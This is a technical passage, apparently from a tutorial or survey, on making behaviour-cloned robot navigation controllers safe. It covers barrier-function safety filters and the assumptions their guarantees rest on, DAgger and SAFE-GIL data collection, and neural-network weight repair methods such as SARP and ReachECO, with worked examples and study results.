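*ShieldNN* included an early test of a filter on a controller trained without obstacles. Ferlez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three agents to drive a simulated car along a curved road. They then placed stationary pedestrians on the road and ran each agent 200 times with the filter and 200 times without it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car hit a pedestrian.

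| Conditions during training | Filter off in the test | Filter on in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5 | 0 |
| Obstacles and filter | 44 | 0 |

The agent that trained without obstacles completed 7.6% of the route on average without the filter and 98.8% with it. The last row shows a risk of training with the filter on. The filter handled avoidance, so the agent in that row had little need to learn it and did much worse than the second agent once the filter was off. By the end of training, it also hit the kerb at a rate of 30%, compared with 8% for the second agent, because a filter that steers away from pedestrians can steer off the road.

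In a 2025 driving study, Xu, Che and Alrifaee instead used a filter to keep a simulated car within the edges of the road. They deliberately stopped training a reinforcement-learning policy too early, then ran it in four road layouts, five times each for 30 seconds. The filter reduced the average number of collisions per run from between 7.0 and 28.6, depending on the layout, to zero. However, it had very strong controls available, since the car was 16 cm long and could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s².

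Tabbara and Sibai's learned barriers also worked well with cloned controllers. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different kind of filter for policies learned by imitation. Before the robot carries out the next few commands, the filter computes all the space the robot could sweep through and checks it for obstacles. It also checks that the robot could still stop safely afterwards. If either check fails, the robot follows the stopping manoeuvre that the filter verified one round earlier.

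In a simulated maze, this raised the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation from 15% to 97%. The stopping planner alone achieved 58%, so the imitation policy contributed a good deal. However, Jung and colleagues deliberately made the unfiltered policy perform especially badly by including wall collisions in its training data and testing it under safety rules it had never trained on.

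The filter helped less in the pick-and-place task. For one type of policy, safe successes rose from 58% to 68%, but the average run took almost twice as many steps because the policy kept outputting moves that the filter rejected. For another type, safe successes fell from 62% to 58%.

A filter can also interfere when the controller is already good. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested one learned filter on a strong and a weak camera-based imitation policy. In these tests, the filter did not override the strong policy unnecessarily.

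### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that h stays positive assumes that the filter has correct information about the obstacle and a correct model of the robot, that it updates frequently, and that the motors can carry out its commands.

If a sensor places an obstacle 5 cm further away than it really is, the filter keeps the robot clear of a disc in the wrong place, and the robot can hit the real obstacle. Adding the largest expected error to the disc's radius fixes this but closes some narrow gaps. The filter can't protect against an obstacle that the sensor misses altogether.

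When an obstacle moves, the condition needs an extra term for its motion. Suppose the disc in the worked example moves towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. With the robot at (−2.6, 0), this makes h fall by an extra 0.6 per second, so for α = 5 the correct command changes from (0.51, −0.08) to (0.03, −0.16). A filter that treats the disc as stationary would let h fall twice as fast as the condition allows. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles moving obstacles with a barrier that depends on time as well as position.

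A robot in an unfamiliar building has no list of disc-shaped obstacles. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to compute h directly from a drone's laser scan and current motion, which avoids the delays and drift of a map. When a new scan gives a negative h at the drone's current state, the filter keeps using the previous scan and estimates how far the drone has moved since. The guarantee holds only if the surroundings are stationary and the trained network is a valid barrier function for every scan.

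If a slope or wheel slip adds a velocity of up to 0.1 m/s towards the disc and the filter doesn't account for it, h can fall below zero until the filter's outward correction balances the disturbance. Given enough time there, the robot can end up about 9 cm inside the protected disc for α = 1 and 2 cm inside for α = 5. So a low α, which gave more clearance before, gives less protection against a steady push.

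*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors in the model. If the disturbance has a known maximum δ, the filter can require ∇h·u + αh ≥ δ|∇h|, where the margin δ|∇h| allows for a disturbance in the worst direction. Singh and colleagues used a margin of this form, reduced at larger distances. In 50 trials with random disturbances of about 0.1 m/s, they had no violations with the margin, compared with violations in about 30% of trials without it. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the one remaining collision in 200 runs with their filter to the difference between their simple model of the car and the simulator's.

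**Update rate.** The condition should hold at every instant, but a computer checks it at intervals of Δt and the robot keeps the same command in between. For a stationary disc and a point robot, h after one interval is

h + Δt ∇h·u + Δt²|u|² ≥ (1 − αΔt)h

so the robot stays outside as long as αΔt is at most 1. At ten commands a second, any α up to 10 is safe. With α = 20, the robot in the worked example reaches x = −2.5, and the next filtered command takes it 9 mm into the disc.

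Other robots need a margin for the movement between checks. Singh and colleagues compared their controller, which updated every 20 milliseconds, with one that updated every 100 milliseconds and included such a margin. Both stayed safe, but the slower one made sharper detours and circled near the goal. Xu, Che and Alrifaee's filter took less than 25 milliseconds per step, within the simulator's 50-millisecond interval.

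**Achievable commands.** The filter in the worked example assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly. With α = 5, it requires braking at up to 3.6 m/s² on a straight approach. If the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 50 cm to stop but has only 24 cm, so it hits the disc at about 0.7 m/s. Keeping α below about 1.75 keeps the required braking within that limit. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) points out more generally that a robot can be well clear of an obstacle but already unable to avoid it because of its speed or heading. The paper's networks learn how much to subtract from the measured distance to account for this.

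A more common approach is to include speed in the state and limit the acceleration. The filter may then have no solution, because a car at full speed can't stop instantly and its brakes may be too weak to satisfy the condition. A point robot that can choose any velocity doesn't have this problem with any number of stationary discs, since standing still always satisfies the condition. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance where safety and motor limits conflict for a class of robots. Xu, Che and Alrifaee warn that a sudden narrowing of the road could leave their own filter without a solution.

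Disturbance margins can cause the same problem at low speed. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the robot was between two obstacles, and each margin required it to move away from one and therefore towards the other, so no command could satisfy both. A filter needs a fallback rule for this situation, such as full braking, and the safety guarantee does not cover what happens after the fallback is used. The *RAIL* filter avoids this by accepting a new command only if a verified stop can follow it.

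### Steering the clone into unfamiliar positions

A safety filter that corrects every unsafe command can still cause a cloned controller to fail at its task. Each correction takes the robot somewhere the network would not have taken it, and the demonstrations may contain nothing similar. The filter keeps the robot safe there but does not help it complete the task.

The one-unit network from the first section never steers sideways. With the filter and the original disc, the robot slides around the disc to about (−2, −0.4), where the filter stops intervening. The robot then drives straight ahead, slows down as usual and comes to rest near (0, −0.4), 40 cm from the goal. Another network, which also commands u_y = 0.5y, matches the same demonstration but amplifies the sideways offset caused by the filter's detour. With this network, the robot is about 3 m to the side when it draws level with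 the goal.

Demonstrations from both sides of the path would prevent this, even if none of them contained an obstacle.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested safety filters on a robot arm that had learned from 50 demonstrations to sort blocks. A person reached into the workspace to take other blocks. A barrier filter pushed the arm away from the person's hand, often into positions outside the training data, and the arm completed the task in 43% of 30 runs. Their own filter never changed the arm's path, but slowed or stopped the arm until the hand had moved. The success rate with this filter was 80%, about the same as with no filter, but without a filter every run broke the safety rules at some point.

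The gap was larger in their simulated tasks. Average success over three tasks was 4% with the barrier filter, 69% with braking along the path, and 70% with the same motion controller and no safety intervention.

Braking worked partly because Römer and colleagues left velocity out of the policy's inputs, so the policy received the same input whether the arm was moving slowly or quickly through a given position. The same is true of the worked example's network, whose only input is position. If a network also took the robot's speed as input, a robot slowed by the filter could produce inputs unlike those in the training data, even on the demonstrated path.

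Brakes that keep the robot on its path work for people and other obstacles that move away, but the robot would wait indefinitely in front of a stationary disc. To get past the disc, it has to take a detour, and the network must be able to drive from wherever the detour ends.

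## Changing the controller: new demonstrations or repaired weights

A safety filter doesn't change the cloned network, which still commands 1 m/s towards the disc at every step. To change these commands, a developer can train the network on new demonstrations or adjust its weights directly until its commands meet a safety condition. Both approaches require the developer to consider the network's inputs first.

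### Adding an obstacle input

A network whose only input is position can learn a detour round an obstacle that never moves. If the obstacle moves between runs, new demonstrations will conflict with each other, so the developer has to add an input that depends on the obstacle before recording them.

The single range sensor from earlier isn't enough either. It measures the free distance towards the goal, so from anywhere on the line y = 0, a disc at (−2, 0.1) and one at (−2, −0.1) give the same reading. The shorter way round is to the right of the first disc and to the left of the second. Several beams pointing in different directions can tell the two discs apart.

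The old network and the old recordings are both still useful. If the developer connects the new inputs with weights of zero, the enlarged network initially gives exactly the same commands as the old one, and training then adjusts it. The empty-floor recordings, with every beam at its maximum, show what to do when nothing is in the way.

### When the demonstrations disagree

Suppose the disc is at (−2, 0), squarely on the path, and several people record detours. At (−3.5, 0), half of them go left with the command (0.7, 0.7), and half go right with (0.7, −0.7). If the network outputs (a, b) there, its mean squared error is

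½[(a − 0.7)² + (b − 0.7)²] + ½[(a − 0.7)² + (b + 0.7)²] = (a − 0.7)² + b² + 0.49

The minimum is at (0.7, 0), which sends the robot straight at the disc, although none of the drivers did that. More data of the same kind doesn't change the minimum. Even with 60% of the drivers going left, the best output is (0.7, 0.14), or 11° to the left, but the robot has to turn at least 19° from there to clear the disc. An error of 0.49 remains at (0.7, 0), so if the error on obstacle runs stays high however large the network is, the demonstrations may conflict.

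The simplest remedy is a consistent expert, for example one that always passes on the right when an obstacle is near the middle of the path. An algorithm can follow this rule exactly, while human demonstrators need to be told it. Mirroring the data would undo the rule, because a mirrored pass on the right becomes a pass on the left.

The averaging problem is sometimes less severe. Han and colleagues mirrored all their data, which guaranteed conflicting examples. A version of their network with plain continuous outputs still succeeded in 93.5% of simulated runs, compared with 98.1% for the version that first selects left, straight or right. A likely reason is that mirrored examples conflict strongly only when the scene is nearly symmetrical. The worst case is a single disc on a straight path, while a scene with several pedestrians and a curved path is rarely close to symmetrical.

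Another remedy is a network that can give different commands for the same input, such as a diffusion policy. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) compared diffusion policies with squared-error regression. In one test, each image was 32 pixels wide and contained one or more toy shapes, and any point inside any shape was a correct answer. The average distance from the answer to the nearest shape was 4.02 for regression, 0.68 for an ordinary diffusion policy and 0.61 for the best version of the paper's own method. That method trains the diffusion policy together with an extra regression output, which helps the shared image-processing layers learn and is removed after training.

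Representing several options did not by itself produce good driving. In a simulated town without traffic, the researchers trained the networks on 34 routes but did not show them which route to follow. At its best point in training, the regression network averaged 125 distance units, always along the same path. The ordinary diffusion policy averaged 52, and Diffusion-2BC averaged 305. These figures are rough because each method had only two training runs. Diffusion was also slow, taking about 0.32 seconds per command compared with 0.05 for regression. A robot using diffusion and moving at 1 m/s would travel about 32 cm between commands.

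A policy that chooses at random also has to stick to its choice. If it picks left or right again every tenth of a second, the sideways movements partly cancel and the robot keeps approaching the disc. Action chunking reduces this problem by carrying out several commands from each choice.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the network's own runs

Even consistent demonstrations mostly show the states that a good driver reaches. A newly trained network may turn too late or too little and end up beside the disc in a position that the expert never visited. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the expert's commands for such positions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell presented it at a conference in 2011. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

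1. Train a network on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the network drive, and record the inputs it receives.
3. Ask the expert which command it would have given for each of those inputs.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the network that does best in closed-loop tests.

In the worked example, the first network drives from (−4, 0) straight to the disc, producing 16 inputs up to x = −2.5. For each input, the expert supplies a command to turn right, more sharply as the disc gets closer. The next network turns, but perhaps only enough to scrape the disc, and the expert then supplies commands for the positions along that path too.

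The earlier bound on the extra cost of plain cloning, T²q, grows with the square of the run length T. The other bound, uTq, grows only linearly, but its q is the error rate on the network's own runs, which DAgger is designed to reduce. If both error rates are 0.1% and one wrong command adds at most u = 5 to the cost, the linear bound is 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200, compared with 10 and 40 for the quadratic bound.

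Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the networks has an error rate on its own runs close to the lowest that any single network of that type could achieve on all the collected data. The guarantee is weak when that lowest rate is high. If the input is position alone and the disc moves between runs, every network of that type makes large errors, and DAgger only collects more conflicting commands for the same positions.

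The method's main risk is in step 2, where a network that can't yet avoid obstacles has to drive among them. In simulation, collisions do no damage. On a real robot, the developer can use soft obstacles and low speeds, or leave a safety filter on while collecting data. The filter then pushes the robot into the unfamiliar positions where filtered clones tend to fail, and the expert supplies commands for those positions.

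Step 3 is easy for an algorithm but hard for a person. In some variants, the expert takes over when the network's commands differ too much from its own. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that staying close to the expert's commands is not the same as avoiding collisions. A deviation of 0.1 m/s is harmless on open floor but may cause a collision when the robot is 2 cm from the disc.

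### SAFE-GIL: pushing the expert towards obstacles

SAFE-GIL collects examples of recovery near obstacles without letting the untrained network drive. The expert stays in control while a program adds a disturbance that pushes the robot towards danger, and the recorder stores the expert's intended command. Suppose the robot is at (−2.7, −0.3), passing the original disc on the right, and the expert commands (0.7, −0.7). For a point robot, the most dangerous push is straight towards the disc's centre. A push of 0.3 m/s in that direction changes the actual velocity to about (0.96, −0.55), but the stored pair still contains (0.7, −0.7).

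For a robot that has to steer, the most dangerous disturbance is harder to find. Ciftci and colleagues first compute, for each state, how close the robot would come to an obstacle if it steered as safely as possible against the worst possible disturbance. Their program then chooses the disturbance that reduces this distance fastest. It varies the disturbance's maximum strength at random from step to step so that the robot does not spend all its time too close to obstacles.

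They tested the method on a simulated unicycle robot that moved at 1 m/s among fixed obstacles and could turn at up to 1 rad/s. As the largest disturbance rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6 rad/s, the clone's collision rate fell from 19% to 11% and then 7%, but the collision-free runs became about 6% worse by the expert's own measure. A disturbance that is too strong can also push the robot into states from which the expert cannot recover.

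Random disturbances did not make the clone safer in this test. This is consistent with the earlier finding that random noise can prevent exponential error growth, because a clone can follow a path stably and still have seen too few training examples close to obstacles. Combining SAFE-GIL with DAgger gave fewer collisions than DAgger alone and better task performance than SAFE-GIL alone.

The researchers then recorded a person flying a small quadrotor between cylinders. The network's inputs included position, velocity and a row of eight depth readings. They flew each clone five times in each of four layouts, two of which were new. Plain cloning collided in 11 of 20 flights, with rates from 20% to 80% across the layouts. SAFE-GIL had no collisions in 20 flights, so the upper 95% limit on its collision rate is 14%. A safety filter on the plain clone prevented all collisions in the easiest layout,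 but in another the quadrotor still collided in 40% of flights. The filter's model assumed that the quadrotor could tilt instantly.

To record demonstrations, SAFE-GIL needs a model of the robot's motion and the location of every obstacle. On an empty floor it has no obstacle to push the robot towards, so it can't replace demonstrations recorded among obstacles.

### Better training on the same data

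*Ratatouille*, the campus-navigation study by Han and colleagues, shows how much a clone can improve without new recordings. In simulation, success rose from 27.8% to 98.1%, with 108 runs behind each figure. On a real robot, with four to six people in each scenario, success rose from 38% to 79% over 24 runs, and collisions fell from 0.06 to 0.01 per metre. The average run time rose from 23.3 to 28.2 seconds, partly because the plain clone often drove directly into people, and the researchers then paused the test until the person had moved.

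Besides mirroring, the two most important changes were using AdamW as the optimiser and disturbing the weights during training. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers moved all the weights 30% of the way towards those of a new random network, then continued training. They suspect this keeps the network able to learn both path-following and avoidance, but have not tested that explanation. Predicting three commands at once helped only a little.

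The improved clone still failed in about a fifth of the real runs, though its collisions tended to be glancing. Its training data also included people from the start. Improvements like these help a network learn more from examples of avoidance, but a data set recorded on an empty floor has no such examples.

### Learning from recorded collisions

Failed runs, which developers usually discard, can also be useful. A recording of the robot driving into the disc shows where the command (1, 0) leads. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use that information without imitating the command.

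The controller was trained with offline reinforcement learning, which uses fixed recordings and a reward. One part of the system estimates future reward from both successful runs and collisions. The controller imitates only the successful runs, with each state-command pair weighted by exp(A), where A is the estimated advantage of the recorded command over what is typical in that state. A command with A = 0.5 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with A = 0, and a command with A = −0.5 counts about 0.6 times as much. Collisions therefore affect which successful commands the controller imitates most closely.

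The recordings came from a simulated robot with a laser scanner in a cluttered room. They included nine samples from successful runs for every one from a collision. The researchers tested each method on 50 tasks in each of three rooms, repeated three times.

| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, successful runs only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Offline learning, successful runs only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
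| Offline learning, collisions simply mixed in | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Offline learning, collisions used only to estimate reward | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Separating the collisions gave the best result and mixing them in gave the worst, both overall and in the hardest room. However, separating them improved on cloning by only 2.2 percentage points, and the standard deviations of those two collision rates are 3.7 and 1.6 points. The method also can't produce a detour that is missing from all the successful runs, because the controller only reweights commands it has seen.

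### Repairing one layer of the network

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) identifies two drawbacks of retraining a network to correct unsafe commands. Someone has to supply the right command for each unsafe input, and gradient descent does not guarantee that the network will satisfy a constraint, even on its training inputs. *Weight repair* instead solves for new weights that satisfy an explicitly stated constraint.

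The 2021 experiment by Majd and colleagues, with a disc at (−1.5, −3), is the example closest to the disc problem here. They changed only the last layer of their 172-parameter network, by solving this problem:

minimise Σ |f(x_n) − u_n|² + δ

subject to the barrier condition at every sampled state x_n, with no weight or bias changing by more than δ.

Here f(x_n) is the repaired network's command and u_n is the expert's original command. The barrier condition is the one the safety filter uses. A second condition keeps the robot moving towards the goal, and the solver may relax it where it conflicts with safety. The sum matters because a small change in weights can have large effects elsewhere. In a two-layer example from the paper, changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects one wrong answer but makes a previously correct one wrong.

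Repairing the last layer is relatively easy. The hidden layers stay fixed, so the solver can compute their outputs in advance, and the commands depend linearly on the 22 unknown weights and biases. The result is a quadratic program. Repairing an earlier layer requires a yes-or-no variable for whether each later ReLU is active at each sample. With 1,000 samples, repairing the second hidden layer would need 10,000 such variables.

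The repaired controller avoided the disc in simulation. It slowed near the disc and behaved much like the original controller farther away. Like the speed-only filter, the barrier condition here limits the robot's speed but not its turning rate. That can be enough for this disc because it lies off every direct route to the goal, so a robot that slows down has time to turn away. If a disc were directly on the path, the robot could stall.

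Last-layer repair can also satisfy every constraint and still produce a useless controller. The one-unit network from the worked example shows why. Its hidden unit outputs zero until x = −1, so the last layer can only give one constant command for the first 3 m. At the recorded position (−2.5, 0), with α = 1, the barrier condition requires

u_x + 0.2u_y ≤ 0.01

The permitted command closest to (1, 0) is about (0.05, −0.19). If the repair uses this command, the robot avoids the disc by moving slowly and almost sideways from the start. By the time it reaches x = −1, a minute later, it is 12 m to the right. The last layer can only recombine what the hidden units compute, and here no hidden unit changes near the disc. Majd and colleagues used ten units, but in some of their other tests the last-layer problem had no solution.

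### What the repair guarantees

In the 2023 paper, Majd and colleagues prove that a repaired network satisfies the constraint at every sample used in the repair, but their proof does not apply between the samples. The repaired controller may also drive along new paths without samples, so its developer has to test it in closed loop or repeat the repair with samples from the repaired controller's runs.

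A safety margin can extend the guarantee to the gaps between samples. Suppose the left side of the barrier condition, which must not be negative, can change by at most 5 for every metre the robot moves. If every position is within 2 cm of a sample, requiring a value of at least 0.1 at the samples keeps it from falling below zero anywhere. This requires a dense grid, with about 125,000 points for a 10 m by 10 m floor and many more if the heading also matters.

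The repair also builds the obstacle's location into the weights. If the disc is moved, the robot still avoids the old location and may hit the disc at the new one, because the network's inputs don't change when the disc moves. A network with range readings as inputs could respond to the move, but the repair would then need a constraint that uses those readings.

### SARP: repairing a network with range readings

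Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, took this step with a method called SARP. The constraint uses a second network, which predicts collisions, instead of a formula for one obstacle.

The first controller was a plain behaviour clone. Its training data came from a person using a joystick to drive a simulated TurtleBot3 through a model hospital, five times from each of two starting points to each of six goals. These 60 runs took half an hour. The clone had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and about 70,000 weights and biases in total. Its 14 inputs were the goal's coordinates, distance and direction, and ten range readings.

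To train the collision predictor, the researchers let the robot wander at random for three hours. The predictor had one hidden layer of 128 units and estimated whether the robot would collide at the next time step. The paper describes the predictor's input as the range readings alone, but the prediction must also depend on the command somehow, because otherwise changing the controller could not change the prediction.

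The repair adjusts all the layers by gradient descent and does not require the robot to drive. Its loss penalises predicted collisions at the recorded states and differences from the original clone's commands. After each round of training, the algorithm increases the collision penalty by half and updates a separate multiplier that also pushes the controller towards meeting the collision constraint. It stops when the predictor predicts no collision at any recorded state.

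The researchers tested each controller on 200 runs in the hospital. They counted a recorded moment as safe if no range reading was below 0.3 m. For comparison, they trained the clone further with two safe reinforcement-learning methods: CPO, which includes the safety constraint in its updates, and DDPG with a safety layer that corrects commands. The table shows results for the versions rewarded only for reaching the goal.

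| Controller | Reached the goal | Safe moments | Simulated driving after the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clone | 68.7% | 74.4% | None |
| SARP, penalty only | 89.8% | 92.7% | 3 hours |
| SARP, penalty and multiplier | 98.1% | 97.8% | 3 hours |
| CPO, short training | 74.4% | 99.3% | 3 hours |
| DDPG with safety layer, short training | 78.2% | 99.8% | 6 hours |
| CPO, long training | 96.8% | 99.7% | 25 hours |
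| DDPG with safety layer, long training | 94.1% | 99.9% | 24 hours |

SARP reached the goal most often and needed far less driving than the long reinforcement-learning runs. But it was less safe by the paper's measure, since the robot was within 30 cm of something in 2.2% of recorded moments, compared with 0.7% or less for the other two methods. These are percentages of moments, not runs, so they are not collision rates.

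The result also depends on the predictor's accuracy. When it fell below 96%, fewer than 90% of runs reached the goal, although more than 94% of moments remained safe. An inaccurate predictor can make the repair steer the robot away from harmless places, including some on the way to the goal.

In SARP, the joystick runs already went round walls and furniture, and the random driving provided examples of collisions. If the robot in the worked example wandered for three hours on its empty floor, it would record no collisions. The predictor would then learn to predict none, and the repair would leave the clone unchanged. The same procedure might work with discs on the floor and enough range readings, but the hospital tests don't show how a repaired controller would perform in a new building.

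### Repairing only the area around a new obstacle

A fixed obstacle that appears after deployment, such as a new pillar, may not justify retraining the whole controller. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the controller only inside a box around the new obstacle. They start with a controller that has a *barrier certificate*, a function (here a neural network) that proves the controller never enters a known unsafe region.

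The method first repairs just the last layer of the certificate. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller inside the box, and if that fails too, it retrains both there. It then checks that the robot stays safe when crossing the edge of the box. It uses a grid with safety margins to cover every state, not just the samples. At the spacing used above, a 2 m box round the disc needs about 5,000 grid points instead of 125,000, which keeps the computation manageable.

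The researchers added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four small simulated control problems, including balancing a pendulum. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, depending on the problem. The second and third took 11 to 86 seconds each, mostly because the method could reuse the previous repair. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded only for the first obstacle, and only in three of the problems. For the second and third obstacles, it did not finish within two hours in any of the four. After five repairs, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's.

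They also compared repair with shielding, which checks and corrects commands during every run. On one problem with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds over 200 runs and shielding took 573. The filter in the worked example may still need less computation than repair, because it takes only a few multiplications per command. A robot 1.5 seconds away from a new disc can't wait for a repair, so it needs a filter or an emergency stop in the meantime. The repaired controller applies only inside a fixed box, so it has to be repaired again if the obstacle moves.

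### When the unsafe command comes earlier

Correcting the last command before a collision may be too late, for example when a robot that needs 50 cm to brake is already 30 cm from the disc. A repair that checks only one step ahead detects such a collision when braking can no longer prevent it.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ReachECO. The method takes a region of possible starting states and computes, step by step, a region that contains every state the robot could reach. When this region touches an unsafe state, it looks for a different command at that step. If none works, it goes back one step at a time, looking for a command that allows a safe continuation. A successful repair proves that every run from the starting region is safe for a set number of steps or, in some cases, forever.

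The method needs a controller that divides the state space into cells and gives one fixed command in each. The method can then change the command in some cells without affecting the others. In an adaptive cruise control task, where a car must not hit a slower one ahead, it repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all time. This took 19 seconds on average when the method was given only the definition of a crash and considered only full braking as a correction. When it was also given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repair changed 8% of the cells, while retraining the same kind of controller on its failures changed 97%.

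In another task, the original controller had no unsafe moments in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been a rare failure that did not occur in those runs, or it may have appeared only because the computed region was larger than the true one.

Reinforcement learning produced the controllers in both 2026 studies, and all the tasks had few state variables. ReachECO also can't directly repair a ReLU clone, because the clone's commands vary continuously within any cell. But the cruise controller receives the distance to the car ahead and the two cars' relative speed, so its repaired commands apply wherever the car ahead is. The network that Majd and colleagues repaired in 2021 lacked this advantage because it received only the robot's own position and heading.
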